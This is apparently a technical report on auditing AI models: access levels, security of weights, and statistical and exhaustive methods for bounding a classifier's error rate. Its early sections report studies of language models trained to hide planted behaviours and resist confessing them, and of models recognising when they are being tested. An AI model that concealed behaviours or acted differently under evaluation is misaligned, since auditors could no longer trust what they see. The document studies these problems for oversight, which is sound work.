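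The auditor succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone. Three extra tools made almost no difference, with success between 34.5% and 35.0%. The first let the auditor write the opening words of the model's answer, the second made the model continue plain text outside the chat format, and the third made it write the user's next message. When Sheshadri and colleagues had another language model write many varied prompts for these tools, success rose to 51.6%, 58.0% and 53.2% respectively.

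The five white-box tools did worse. On models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, they raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models that had learned from conversations, the average stayed at about 34%. One tool, which altered the activations to make the model more honest, cut overall success to 22.3%.

The experiment compares particular tools as much as levels of access, so it does not show that weights are useless to an auditor. More and better prompts raised success from about 35% to as much as 58% with no change in access, while the white-box tools that read activations used 50 generic prompts. Sheshadri and colleagues call the three best tools black-box, but an outside evaluator would need some grey-box access to use them, because an ordinary chat window does not let a user write the start of the model's answer or remove the chat format.

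The gains also depended heavily on how the models had learned their behaviour. With plain-text continuation and varied prompts, the auditor succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models trained on documents. Most of the gain disappeared on models trained on conversations that also had the stronger training against confessing. Hidden behaviours that arise by accident in ordinary training may not resemble those in either group of models.

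The auditor in *AuditBench* also knew that every model had a hidden behavior, so the scores don't measure false alarms. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* includes clean models as well as models with planted flaws. Its auditor, GPT-6 Astra, can run calculations and query the model but cannot open the model's files. In a side experiment, the auditor also had the weights of two clean neural networks, so that comparison can show whether access to weights prevents false alarms, but not whether it helps an auditor find a real flaw.

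### The dispute over how much access is enough

Casper and colleagues argue against black-box audits largely because a model has too many possible inputs to test. An auditor has to guess which ones matter and tends to miss rare failures such as backdoors, which appear only when the input contains a secret trigger. A developer who knows the test questions can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

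They also argue that a model's internals can provide evidence that a failure is absent. Suppose an auditor worries that a chatbot adapts its answers to the user's politics. With queries alone, the auditor can only collect more conversations in which it does not. If none of the classifiers the auditor tried could predict from the activations whether the user was conservative or liberal, the auditor would have a better reason to believe that the answers do not depend on the user's politics. This would not be proof, because a better classifier might succeed.

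Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, defend black-box access as the minimum that every auditor should have. They argue that an unacceptable answer is definite evidence about the system, whereas evidence from other kinds of access is less conclusive. An auditor can also use the same tests on systems with different designs, repeat them easily after each update, and try cases that have not yet arisen. Cen and Alur accept that queries cannot reveal a developer's intentions or show whether it followed good practice. They treat an audit as a hypothesis test to decide how much further access it needs. The auditor chooses a presumption, for example that the system complies with the law, and a tolerable rate of wrong verdicts. The evidence needed to overturn the presumption then determines how much access the auditor needs.

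Casper and colleagues agree with Cen and Alur that black-box access alone is sometimes not enough. They differ more over full access. Cen and Alur consider it often unnecessary, because an audit that has to work for many systems cannot be tailored to the internals of each one. Cen and Alur's approach suits the carmaker's requirements. A random sample of labels can establish R3, and asking for the weights as well would add cost and delay. R4 covers far too many images to query, so Casper and colleagues are right that queries alone are not enough for it.

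In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) reviewed published research and interviewed AI researchers. They found that sending prompts and reading answers was enough for many evaluations at the time, but might not be enough for later models.

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), published in May with the auditing institute AVERI, argues that this point has arrived. Apollo Research tests AI models for deception, and its main concern is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. The paper cites Anthropic's analysis of its Mythos Preview model, in which signs of this awareness appeared in the written reasoning in 0.8% of cases and in the activations in 6.5%. A verifier who could see only the reasoning text would have missed most of these signs.

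At minimum, Apollo Research asks for raw reasoning text, fine-tuning access, versions of the model with fewer safeguards, and the activations the model produces while answering. This is less than the title suggests. Only the activations go beyond AL2, and the list does not include the weights. Apollo Research also wants outside evaluators to have any tool that a developer uses internally to make a model less aware of being tested. It carries out this kind of evaluation for developers, so it has an interest in the outcome. The *AuditBench* results give reason for caution about how much today's activation tools can find, though its models had learned to hide a behaviour when questioned, not to behave better during tests.

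### Theft, leaks and secure access

The 21 queries that let a verifier prove something about the hospital's risk model would also let a competitor copy it. Developers of language models face a milder version of this problem. A language model's final layer uses fixed weights to turn a list of d internal numbers into a score for every possible token. Anyone who collects enough complete lists of scores can work out d, which is one measure of the model's size. Charnock and colleagues count this among the risks of releasing token probabilities. They also worry that an evaluator might misuse a version without safety training, or test models for several companies and carry knowledge from one company to another.

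Hurel and colleagues consulted 39 experts, in three workshops and individually, and rated the risks of each kind of access as low, medium or high. Google supported the project, and they describe the ratings as indicative. They rated the ability to change a model's weights or safety controls as the most dangerous, with a high risk of tampering, bypassed safeguards and real-world harm. Access to read the internals carried a high risk of theft and accidental exposure. Even plain queries carried a medium risk of theft, because a competitor can train a new model on the answers. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have done this through OpenAI's ordinary interface, so refusing evaluators deeper access would not remove the risk of theft.

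The clearest case of a leak after a developer gave outsiders access came in 2023, when Meta sent the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers without restricting what they could do with the files. The full model soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. Most proposals for secure access would avoid giving researchers copies of the weights.

Casper and colleagues propose letting auditors send programs to the developer's servers. The programs can use the weights and activations, but the auditor receives only the results. In a variant, auditors first develop their tests on a mock model that they can inspect freely, and the developer then runs the finished tests on the real one. Such an interface is hard to design because some harmless-looking results, such as products of weights and activations, could be enough to reconstruct the weights. The other main option is for auditors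 to work in a secure room at the developer's site, much as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors visit nuclear facilities. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, preferred on-site evaluation but considered it unfeasible at the time.

Hurel and colleagues match safeguards to particular risks. To prevent theft, they recommend protected hardware that stops anyone from exporting the weights, logs of every session, and contracts that oblige evaluators to delete their data. Passwords and access keys should expire automatically when an evaluation ends. They also call for shared definitions of the access levels, common security standards, and regular revision of the risk ratings as incidents become known. All of this takes staff time. Charnock and colleagues note that some protected computing systems still require every party to be online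 at once, but they consider AL2 feasible for the leading developers today.

This kind of remote access protects the developer better than the verifier. An auditor who sends a program to someone else's server has to trust that the server ran it on the right model, just as the carmaker does with R5. Bucknall and Trager recommend that developers offer researchers an interface that shows which model is in use and keeps older versions available after an update. A verifier could then repeat an earlier test on the version it was meant for, but would still have only the supplier's word that the version had not changed.

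## Bounding the violation rate by random sampling

A verifier can test R3, the limit of 1 misreading in 1,000 signs, using only the service's labels for a random sample of photographs. The calculation does not depend on the network's size, so the same sample works for a model with a thousand parameters and one with a hundred billion. The result depends on how many photographs the verifier draws, how it chooses them and when it decides to stop.

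### A sample with no violations

Let p be the true violation rate. One random input passes with probability 1 − p, so n independent inputs all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If the model is worse than the permitted rate r, this probability is below (1 − r)ⁿ. A verifier who wants to accept such a model with probability at most δ therefore needs

(1 − r)ⁿ ≤ δ, or n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − r).

For R3, r is 0.001 and δ is 0.05, which gives 2,994.2, so the verifier needs 2,995 photographs. If the service reads all of them correctly, the verifier can claim with 95% confidence that it misreads at most 1 sign in 1,000. This means that a service that misreads more than 1 sign in 1,000 would pass the test less than 5% of the time, not that this service has a 95% chance of being good enough.

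For small rates the formula is close to 3/r at 95% confidence and 4.6/r at 99%. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99% therefore increases the sample only from 2,995 photographs to 4,603, but a stricter threshold can require far more. The safety budget worked out earlier allowed one misreading in six million signs, or 1.7 × 10⁻⁷, and confirming that rate takes about 18 million photographs without a single error. Running them through the model would take five hours at a thousand queries a second. Labeling them would take much longer, because somebody has to establish what each sign shows. At ten seconds a photograph, that is 50,000 hours of work, or about 25 years for one full-time employee.

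### When some violations turn up

A rule that tolerates no violations often rejects good models. A service that misreads 1 sign in 10,000 is ten times better than R3 demands, yet it has a 26% chance of making at least one error in 2,995 photographs. The verifier can avoid this by deciding beforehand to accept up to k violations and drawing a larger sample. A model with violation rate p produces at most k violations in n inputs with probability

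the sum, for i from 0 to k, of C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ.

The verifier sets p to the permitted rate and increases n until the sum is at most δ. The sum gets smaller as p grows, so a worse model is even less likely to pass. This is an exact binomial test, and for R3 at 95% confidence it gives the following choices.

| Misreadings allowed | Photographs needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1 in 2,000 | Chance of passing if it is 1 in 10,000 |
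|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | about 4,740 | 31% | 92% |
| 3 | about 7,750 | 46% | 99% |
| 10 | about 16,960 | 77% | over 99.9% |

A supplier whose service is only slightly better than the threshold should prefer one of the larger tests, because it would probably fail the smallest. A verifier can also use the same sum to calculate an upper bound on the rate from a test result. If a verifier tested the planned 2,995 photographs and found one misreading, the largest p for which the sum still reaches 0.05 is about 1 in 630. This is the 95% upper bound on the rate, though the sample has not established R3.

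### PROVERO and the margin around a threshold

A fixed sample size wastes queries when the true violation rate is far from the threshold, and a verifier may not know whether it is. *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (Baluta, Chua and colleagues, 2020) presents PROVERO, a tool that draws samples in stages and stops as soon as it can answer yes or no. The user chooses a threshold θ, a margin η and an error probability δ. PROVERO should answer yes if the violation rate is at most θ and no if it is above θ + η, in each case with probability at least 1 − δ.

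The guarantee does not cover rates between θ and θ + η, so a yes supports only the claim that the rate is at most θ + η. If a verifier sets both θ and η to 0.001, a yes shows a rate of at most 2 in 1,000, which is not enough for R3. Setting both to 0.0005 would lower that bound to 1 in 1,000, which is enough.

PROVERO is built from a test that compares two rates, θ₁ and a higher one, θ₂. It draws N samples and checks whether the observed fraction of violations falls below or above a cut-off between the two rates. The test must rarely put a model with rate θ₁ above the cut-off, or a model with rate θ₂ below it. Standard inequalities called Chernoff bounds limit the chance that the observed fraction strays far from the true rate. With error probability δ on each side, the cut-off has to lie at least √(3θ₁ ln(1/δ)/N) above θ₁ and at least √(2θ₂ ln(1/δ)/N) below θ₂. Both distances must fit into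 the gap between the rates, and solving for N gives

N = (√(3θ₁) + √(2θ₂))² × ln(1/δ) / (θ₂ − θ₁)².

The gap appears squared in the denominator, so a narrow gap needs far more samples than a wide one. PROVERO therefore starts with the widest gaps it can. Below the threshold, it compares 0 with θ, and a low count rules out any rate above θ, so the answer is yes. Above the threshold, it compares θ + η with 1, and a high count rules out any rate up to θ + η, so the answer is no. If neither test gives an answer, PROVERO halves both gaps by moving their outer ends towards the threshold, then tries again. Once the gaps have shrunk to the size of the margin, it runs a last test between θ and θ + η, which needs the most samples.

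Each test in this series might give a wrong answer, and the chance of at least one error grows with the number of tests. PROVERO therefore calculates the largest number of tests it could need, which is 3 + log₂(θ/η) + log₂((1 − θ − η)/η) when neither logarithm is negative, and divides δ equally among them. With θ = 0.1, η = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, that is about 19 tests, each with an error probability of roughly 0.0005. Each test then needs only about 65% more samples than it would with the full δ, because the sample size depends on the logarithm of δ.

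Baluta and colleagues use the same settings to show how many samples stopping early can save. Estimating the rate directly to within half the margin takes 12 ln(1/δ)/η² samples, which is over 55 million. They report that PROVERO needs 4,246 if the true rate is 0.3, far above the threshold. In their illustration, it first compares 0.03 with 0.06, which cannot produce a yes, and then 0.15 with 0.25, which produces a no. The total depends on which gaps PROVERO tests and how it divides the error probability.

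The figure of 55 million overstates the saving because direct estimation doesn't use the threshold. An ordinary binomial test of 0.1 against 0.101, with a 1% chance of error on each side, needs about 2 million samples. PROVERO's early stopping still needs far fewer, but only when the true rate is much farther from the threshold than the margin.

### Tests on 38 networks

Baluta and colleagues tested PROVERO on 33 classifiers of handwritten digits and five large image classifiers, the largest with about 50 million hidden units. For each image, PROVERO checked whether the adversarial density, the fraction of altered copies within a given distance that get a different label, was low. It gave a yes or no in more than 95% of cases for the digit classifiers and more than 98% for the large ones. ERAN, a white-box verifier of that time, ran out of time on all five large networks. White-box tools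 have since become much stronger, so that comparison is out of date. The tools also checked different properties, since ERAN tried to prove that no altered copy gets a different label and PROVERO tried to show only that few do.

On the digit classifiers, with a threshold of 0.0001, a margin of 0.001 and 99% confidence, PROVERO drew an average of 80,424 samples per image. This is 687 times fewer than direct estimation, but a verifier could meet both of PROVERO's guarantees at these settings with an exact binomial test that draws 10,550 altered copies and accepts up to four violations. PROVERO needs extra samples at every stage because it uses Chernoff bounds, which are convenient for proofs but loose for small rates. For a rate claim such as R3, where the threshold is low and a good model rarely fails, the binomial test is usually the better choice.

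PROVERO and the binomial test also work on models that can give different answers to the same input, as long as each run is independent of the others. Baluta and colleagues tested PROVERO on a network that adds random noise to its own calculations, where white-box tools such as ERAN do not apply. PROVERO needed 20,753 samples per image.

### Estimating rates too small to count

Showing that the violation rate is below one in a million by counting violations takes millions of samples. Some methods avoid this by using the model's scores, which show how close each input came to a violation. These methods need grey-box access if the ordinary interface returns only a label, although their developers often describe them as black-box.

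*RoMA* (Levy and Katz, 2021) extrapolates from the scores using a normal distribution. The method takes one image and makes, for instance, 1,000 copies, each with a small random change. For every copy, it records the highest score that the model gives to any label other than the original one. It then uses the Anderson–Darling test, which gives extra weight to extreme values, to check whether these scores follow a normal distribution. If they do, their mean and standard deviation determine how often the model would give a wrong label a score above some cut-off on a new copy. In one example, the scores had a mean of 0.499 and a standard deviation of 0.059. A cut-off of 0.6 is about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean, so about 96% of altered copies should stay below it.

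The scores usually do not follow a normal distribution. On VGG16, a standard image network, the scores for fewer than 13% of 10,000 test images initially passed the normality check. RoMA then applies a Box–Cox transformation, which replaces each score x with (x^λ − 1)/λ, or with ln x when λ is 0, and chooses λ to make the result as close to normal as possible. If the transformed scores pass the check, RoMA applies the same transformation to the cut-off and continues. If they fail, it reports a failure instead of an estimate. With this step, RoMA produced estimates for 90% of the images in one experiment and 82% of the runs in another.

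On average, a random change caused a confident error 2.9% of the time for pictures of cats and 0.6% of the time for pictures of trucks. These averages cannot include images for which RoMA failed, which may be more or less fragile than the rest. A wrong label with a score below the 60% cut-off does not count as a violation, because Levy and Katz expect a safety-critical system to warn its operator when the score is low. R3 counts every misreading, so the carmaker could not use RoMA's figure without changing the requirement.

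The Anderson–Darling test does not guarantee that RoMA is sound, although Levy and Katz argue that it does because RoMA never treats a non-normal distribution as normal. The test can miss a departure from the bell curve, so passing it does not prove that the scores follow one, and 1,000 scores contain little information about events rarer than 1 in 1,000. Suppose that one altered copy in 10,000 gets a wrong label with a score of 90%, while the scores of all the others follow a bell curve well below the cut-off. A sample of 1,000 copies would include no such case about 90% of the time. RoMA would then report a violation rate near zero, and its output would not reveal the mistake.

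*Towards Robust LLMs* (Levy, Ashrov and Katz, 2025) compared RoMA with an exact method that divides up the whole input space. On the six small networks where the exact method finished, RoMA's estimates were within one percentage point of the true violation rates. But those rates ranged from about 10% to 95%, where counting the violations in 10,000 random inputs would be just as accurate. An error of one percentage point is also ten times R3's threshold. On networks from the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance system, RoMA estimated violation rates between about 1% and 3%, but the exact method did not finish within 24 hours, so nobody knows how accurate those estimates were.

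In the same paper, Levy and colleagues tested two versions of a language model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative, replacing single letters to imitate typing errors. The scores failed the normality check even after the transformation, but the estimates, 94.44% and 93.94%, were close to the 94.61% and 93.84% found by trying every possible replacement. However, the violations were again common, and a method that is accurate for common violations can be wrong about rare ones. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) base a regulatory proposal on RoMA and accept that its formal guarantee no longer holds when the scores are not normal.

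RoMA describes the surroundings of a single image. In *gRoMA*, Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz (2023) extend it to a whole category by averaging RoMA's results over a sample of images that the model labels correctly. They tested a network with about 800,000 parameters, using 100 images for each of ten categories. The scores ranged from 99.52% for cats and ships to 99.91% for aeroplanes, with a stated error margin of five percentage points. With that margin, the violation rate for a category that scored 99.52% could be over 5%.

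Even the five-point margin depends on an assumption about the range of the robustness scores. The margin comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the chance that an average strays far from its true value when every result lies in a known range. Robustness scores can lie anywhere from 0 to 1, and for that range the inequality allows a chance of up to 61% that an average over 100 images is more than five points too high. The tool's much smaller figure, below 0.16% for every category, assumes that all scores lie within five standard deviations of the average, with the standard deviation estimated from the sample. A few fragile images that the sample missed would make this assumption false. Hoeffding's inequality also works poorly for low rates. Showing that R3's rate is within 0.001 of an observed rate of zero would take about 1.5 million photographs with Hoeffding's inequality, compared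 with 2,995 with the binomial rule.

### Reaching a rare violation in steps

Webb, Rainforth and Teh (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, use multilevel splitting, which does not assume a bell curve. This method expresses one tiny probability as a product of larger ones. An input usually has to come close to being a violation before it becomes one, so the method first estimates how often inputs come fairly close, then how often those inputs come closer still, and so on.

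Suppose a verifier wants to know how often random changes to a photograph make the service misread it. The score margin M, the correct label's lead over its nearest rival, measures how close each altered copy is to being misread, which happens when M falls below zero. The verifier makes 1,000 altered copies and finds the level of M that the lowest 100 fall below, which about one random change in ten will reach. The verifier then duplicates those 100 copies until there are 1,000 again and makes many small random changes to each, undoing any that take M back above the level. The changes must also preserve the original distribution of alterations. This produces a new sample from the tenth of alterations closest to a misreading, and the verifier can repeat the process with the lowest 100 of these. If the level is still above zero after six rounds, but 17% of the resulting sample are misreadings,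 the estimated rate is 0.1⁶ × 0.17, or 1.7 × 10⁻⁷. With 100 small changes per copy in each round, this takes about 600,000 queries.

The method needs a graded score. If the service returns only a label, the verifier cannot tell which correctly read copies are closest to being misread, so it cannot choose the closest 100. The score must also fall as copies get closer to being misread. If the misreadings lie in a small pocket and M stays high all around it, the sample moves towards other parts of the input space and the estimate comes out too low. Webb and colleagues acknowledge that the method gives certainty only when it finds a violation, and a statistical estimate otherwise. Baluta and colleagues add that, unlike PROVERO, it does not let the user set a confidence level in advance.

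A more practical limitation for R3 is that both RoMA and multilevel splitting start from an image with a known label and alter it. Small random changes to one photograph do not produce the next sign a car will meet, so neither method measures an error rate over real roads. Splitting could help if the carmaker had a simulator that draws signs in all kinds of weather and labels each one correctly, but it would then measure the error rate over the simulator's roads.

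A verifier with access to the weights can compute a guaranteed range for the violation rate instead of an estimate. In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) use samples only to decide how to divide the input space into boxes. They then use CROWN, a white-box tool, to prove that some boxes are entirely safe and others entirely unsafe. Adding up the probabilities of these boxes gives lower and upper limits on the violation rate.

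### Stopping when the result looks good

The formulas for fixed samples assume that the verifier chose the sample size in advance. Suppose a verifier plans to test 2,995 photographs, finds one misreading, and then extends the test to 4,742 because the table shows that one misreading is acceptable at that size. Each rule on its own wrongly passes a service at the limit 5% of the time, but using both gives the service two chances to pass and raises the probability to 7.6%. A verifier who kept extending the test would almost certainly end up passing a service only just over the limit.

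One remedy is to divide the error probability between the planned looks at the results, as PROVERO does. If each look is allotted 2.5%, the verifier accepts after 3,688 photographs if none was misread. Otherwise, the verifier continues to about 5,570 photographs and accepts if only one was misread in total.

A sequential test allows the verifier to look after every photograph. For R3, start a tally at 1. Multiply it by 0.9995/0.999 after each correct reading, halve it after each misreading, and accept the service if the tally ever reaches 20. If the service misreads exactly 1 sign in 1,000, the tally changes on average by a factor of

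0.999 × (0.9995/0.999) + 0.001 × 0.5 = 1,

so it has no tendency to grow, and for a worse service it tends to shrink. A tally that starts at 1, never becomes negative and does not grow on average has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The verifier can therefore stop at any time and keep the 95% confidence. This is a version of the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. It accepts after 5,987 photographs if there are no misreadings, and each misreading adds nearly 1,400. That is twice the fixed sample, which is the price of being free to stop. On PROVERO's example, with a true rate of 0.3, a test of this kind would need about 2,100 samples on average.

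### Choosing the claim after seeing the sample

A related mistake is to use the same sample to choose a claim and to support it. If all the misreadings happen at night, the carmaker might claim R3 for daytime only and cite the daytime photographs it already has as evidence. The claim may be true, but the carmaker chose it because those photographs contained no misreadings.

In *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2026) looked for regions of the input space where a network's output has a required property. They ran the network on 20,000 random inputs, used decision trees to divide the space into boxes, and picked out the boxes that contained no violations. If a box had too few inputs to support the bound on its violation rate, they drew fresh samples inside it and kept the box only if every new input passed. The zero-violation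 rule sets the sample size at 1,379 inputs per box for 99.9% confidence that at most 0.5% of inputs in the box violate the property.

On two of three control tasks, violations made up about 3.5% of the chosen regions without the fresh samples, seven times the permitted amount, and 0.3% with them. On the third and simplest task, the fresh samples made little difference because the first choice of boxes was already good enough. The carmaker can fix its problem the same way, by taking a new random sample of daytime photographs.

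### Samples that are not independent

Every bound so far assumes independent samples. A car's camera takes many frames of each sign as the car approaches, and if the service misreads one frame, it will probably misread the next. Suppose 3,000 photographs consist of ten frames of each of 300 signs. In the worst case, the service gets all ten frames of a sign right or all ten wrong, so the sample contains only 300 independent results. Finding no violations then bounds the violation rate at 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 1,000. For the same reason, the 101 brightness versions of each photograph that R1 requires cannot enlarge the sample for R3.

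To avoid this, the verifier should draw signs at random and then take one random frame of each. If the frames come from a few test drives, signs on the same drive may share fog or a dirty lens, so the verifier should treat the drive as the sampling unit. The service can also create dependence, for instance if earlier queries affect later answers, so each query should start a new session.

### Samples from the wrong distribution

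A sample gives no evidence about inputs that its distribution leaves out, and little about those it makes rare. When Levy and colleagues tested gRoMA on aeroplanes, they used pictures of one airliner, the Airbus A320-200, which also appears in the training data. They expected a high score and got the highest of all, 99.91%, but that result can't be generalised to all aeroplanes.

If no photograph is more than w times as likely on the road as in the test, the error rate on the road is at most w times the rate in the test. Suppose 2% of the test photographs show snow, but 20% of those taken on the road in a northern winter do. If the service makes all its errors in snow, an error rate of 1 in 1,000 in the test could become 1 in 100 on the road.

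A carmaker who does not know the mixture of weather can test each kind separately. With five kinds and a 1% error probability for each, the verifier needs 4,603 clean photographs of every kind, or about 23,000 in total. If all five samples are clean, the verifier can claim with 95% confidence that the violation rate is at most 1 in 1,000 in every kind of weather, and therefore in any mixture. The photographs still have to be representative within each kind, and a clean result for "snow" from one mild winter may not hold in a blizzard.

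### Reading a low rate as security

None of these bounds restricts an attacker, because an attacker does not draw inputs at random. If each colour value in a 32 by 32 image may move up or down by one step, and only one version in a thousand gets the wrong label, the number of wrong versions still has 1,463 digits, and an attacker needs to find only one. Levy and Katz state that RoMA deals with accidental changes, such as scratches on a lens, not malicious ones.

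Baluta and colleagues found that images whose violations are hard to hit at random also tend to be harder to attack. For each image, they measured "adversarial hardness", the largest distance at which PROVERO still reports a density below 1 in 1,000, and compared it with the smallest distance at which a white-box attack succeeded. The average correlation across their networks was 0.858 for one standard attack and 0.844 for another. They suggest using hardness alongside attacks to compare the robustness of two networks.

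The evidence for that use is weaker than the averages suggest. Each correlation compares 25 images within one network, so it does not directly test whether hardness ranks different networks correctly. For Inception-v3, one of the five large networks, the correlations were only 0.58 and 0.49. The lowest of all, 0.39, came from a digit classifier trained to be robust, the kind a buyer worried about attacks would choose. A correlation also does not give the carmaker the distance at which an attack on a particular photograph succeeds. Hardness can help a verifier decide which photographs to attack first, but R4 requires an argument that covers the worst alteration within the stated distance, however rare it is.

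## Proving worst-case claims with added assumptions or a wrapper

R1, R2 and R4 are claims about every altered version of a photograph, so a low violation rate doesn't rule out a version that fails. R1 allows so few versions of each photograph that the verifier can run the service on all of them. R2 can be proved if the supplier can state a limit on how fast the service's scores change as a photograph rotates. R4 covers too many versions for either method, but the carmaker can wrap the service in a program that adds noise and takes a vote, and then prove a claim about the wrapped service.

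### Running every version of a photograph

VeriVis, a tool that Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) presented in *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning*, can test a model exhaustively on rotations between 0 and 10 degrees, even though that range contains infinitely many angles. This is possible because each pixel in a digital image has a whole-number position and, in each colour, a whole-number value from 0 to 255. Two angles that differ by a millionth of a degree nearly always give the same image after rounding, so one query covers both.

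VeriVis finds the angles that matter by following each pixel along the circle it traces as the image turns. The pixel lands in a new position only when it crosses a line halfway between two rows or two columns. VeriVis lists the angles of all these crossings and queries the model once for each. An image of 224 by 224 pixels needs at most 95,496 queries for rotations of up to 2 degrees in either direction.

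Brightness is much simpler. R1 allows 101 versions of each photograph, and running them all costs about ten cents at $0.001 a query, the price Pei and colleagues paid commercial services in 2017. Checking R2's 10-degree range would take about 480,000 queries for a 224 by 224 photograph, or $480. Sending them one at a time would take three to five days at the speeds Pei and colleagues measured.

The verifier cannot save queries by testing only the darkest and brightest versions. In an example from the same paper, blurring changed the label at every setting above a certain strength, but brightness changes did so at scattered values with no obvious pattern.

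Pei and colleagues used VeriVis to test 12 properties on 15 systems. Each property required the output to stay the same, or nearly the same, under one kind of change to the image, such as blurring, contrast, rotation, or covering part of it. The systems were six classifiers trained on ImageNet (a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes), four networks that steer a car, and five commercial services from Google, Clarifai, IBM, Microsoft and Amazon. VeriVis found violations in all 15. Cost and network delays limited the tests of the commercial services to seven properties and ten images each. These tests included 200 brightness changes of up to 100 levels. The average number that changed the label ranged from 25 for Clarifai to about 100 for Microsoft. The brightness range tested was twice as wide as R1's, so these figures do not show how often the services would have failed R1.

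In the paper's headline result, verification succeeded for 31.7% of test images on average. This average covers one classifier, MobileNet, and only four of the 12 properties, each of which needed three or four queries per image. One of the four required the label to stay the same when the image was mirrored and turned upside down, which few owners of a sign-reading model would need. The figure therefore reflects how easily those four changes alter MobileNet's labels more than how often exhaustive checking works. The method always gives an answer if the verifier can make all the queries it needs.

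Exhaustive checking works only if the service is deterministic and the verifier has listed every version the claim covers. VeriVis's list of angles is complete for software that moves whole pixels, but many programs blend neighbouring pixels as they rotate an image. The blended colours pass through many more whole-number values, so the number of distinct images is far larger, though still finite. Combining changes also multiplies the number of queries, and checking every brightness at every angle would take about 48 million per photograph.

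Random sampling can extend the result beyond the photographs the verifier tested. Suppose the carmaker draws 2,995 photographs at random and the service reads all 101 versions of each one correctly. The rule for a sample with no violations then lets the carmaker claim with 95% confidence that at most 1 photograph in 1,000 has any brightness version that the service misreads. The test takes about 302,000 queries, or roughly $300 at the 2017 price. The claim limits the rate of failing photographs, and a photograph passes only if the service reads every brightness version correctly. This is probably the strongest form of R1 that anyone can establish from labels alone.

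### Using a limit on how fast scores change

Verifying R2 takes far fewer queries if the verifier can see scores and knows how quickly they can change. Let M(θ) be the score margin after a rotation of θ degrees, meaning the correct label's score minus the highest score of any other label. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and M changes by at most 0.2 per degree, a limit called a Lipschitz constant for rotation.

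The verifier queries the service at every half degree from −10 to 10, which takes 41 queries. Any other angle lies within a quarter of a degree of a tested one, so its margin is lower than the tested one's by at most 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. If all 41 margins are above 0.05, the service reads the photograph correctly at every angle in the range.

Using both neighbours of an untested angle gives a tighter limit. If M is 0.30 at one test angle and 0.34 at the next, the verifier can draw a line falling from each at 0.2 per degree. The lines meet at

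(0.30 + 0.34)/2 − 0.2 × 0.5/2 = 0.27,

so the margin cannot drop below 0.27 between those two angles. Across the whole range, the lines form a sawtooth that always lies on or below the true margin.

DeepGO, the tool in *Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* by Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska (2018), runs the model at the lowest point of this sawtooth, which replaces the tooth there with two shallower ones. It repeats this until the sawtooth's lowest point is within a chosen error of the lowest value found so far. For changes to several inputs, it nests one such search inside another.

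Ruan and colleagues tried DeepGO on seven networks that read handwritten digits from images of 14 by 14 pixels. In each test, the eight pixels of one patch could take any values. For one image of a zero, the network's confidence in "0" could fall from 99.95% to 74.36% at worst, so no change to that patch could alter the label. The number of queries DeepGO needs does not depend on the number of neurons, which made it faster than the white-box tools of 2018 on larger networks. But the number of queries grows steeply with the number of inputs that may change. These tests varied only 8 of 196 pixels, while R4 lets every colour value change.

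DeepGO calculates its Lipschitz constant from the network's weights and activation functions, the fixed formulas applied within its layers. The carmaker has neither, so the supplier would have to calculate the constant and disclose it, which would reveal much less than disclosing the weights. The verifier would still have to trust the figure, but could disprove it by finding two nearby angles whose margins differ by more than the constant allows.

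A constant that holds for the whole network may also be much larger than necessary. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) describes such constants as very loose for expressive networks. If the supplier could prove only a constant of 20 per degree instead of 0.2, the verifier would need 4,001 queries for the same guarantee. That is still feasible for one angle, but a grid that also covers horizontal and vertical shifts, with the same number of steps for each, would need about 64 billion queries instead of 69,000.

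The rotation software matters here too, but in the opposite way from VeriVis. Software that moves whole pixels makes the image jump at certain angles, so no Lipschitz constant for rotation exists. Software that blends neighbouring pixels limits the rate of change, as Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023) prove in *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks*. Rounding the blended colours to whole numbers before sending them to the model brings back small jumps. Each colour value moves by at most half a level, so the verifier can allow for rounding, but only with a second constant that limits how much the margin responds to changes in colour.

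### Estimating the constant from queries

The verifier has to ask for the constant because measurements can only give a lower bound on it, and the proof needs an upper bound. The verifier can estimate the constant by dividing the difference between two margins by the difference between their angles and taking the largest such slope. But the true constant is at least as large as the slope between every pair of angles, including untested ones, so it may exceed this estimate.

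Suppose the margin is 0.4 at all 41 test angles, so the slope between each pair of neighboring tests is zero. The margin could still fall to −0.1 halfway between two tests and recover by the next, which would take a slope of only 2 per degree. More queries leave less room for such a dip but never rule it out. A sound constant has to come from information about the model, so this is a grey-box method even when the ordinary interface returns scores.

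Some later tools estimate the constant anyway. Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2023) describe one, DeepAgn, in *Model-Agnostic Reachability Analysis on Deep Neural Networks*. It extends DeepGO's method to recurrent networks, which process sequences such as speech, and needs only the model's scores. It estimates the constant by multiplying the largest slope found so far by a factor above 1. Ruan and colleagues had already suggested this for DeepGO as a way to speed up the search, and both papers justify it by showing that the estimate exceeds the true constant in the limit of infinitely many queries. No actual run reaches that limit, and if the largest slope found so far is zero, the estimate is also zero.

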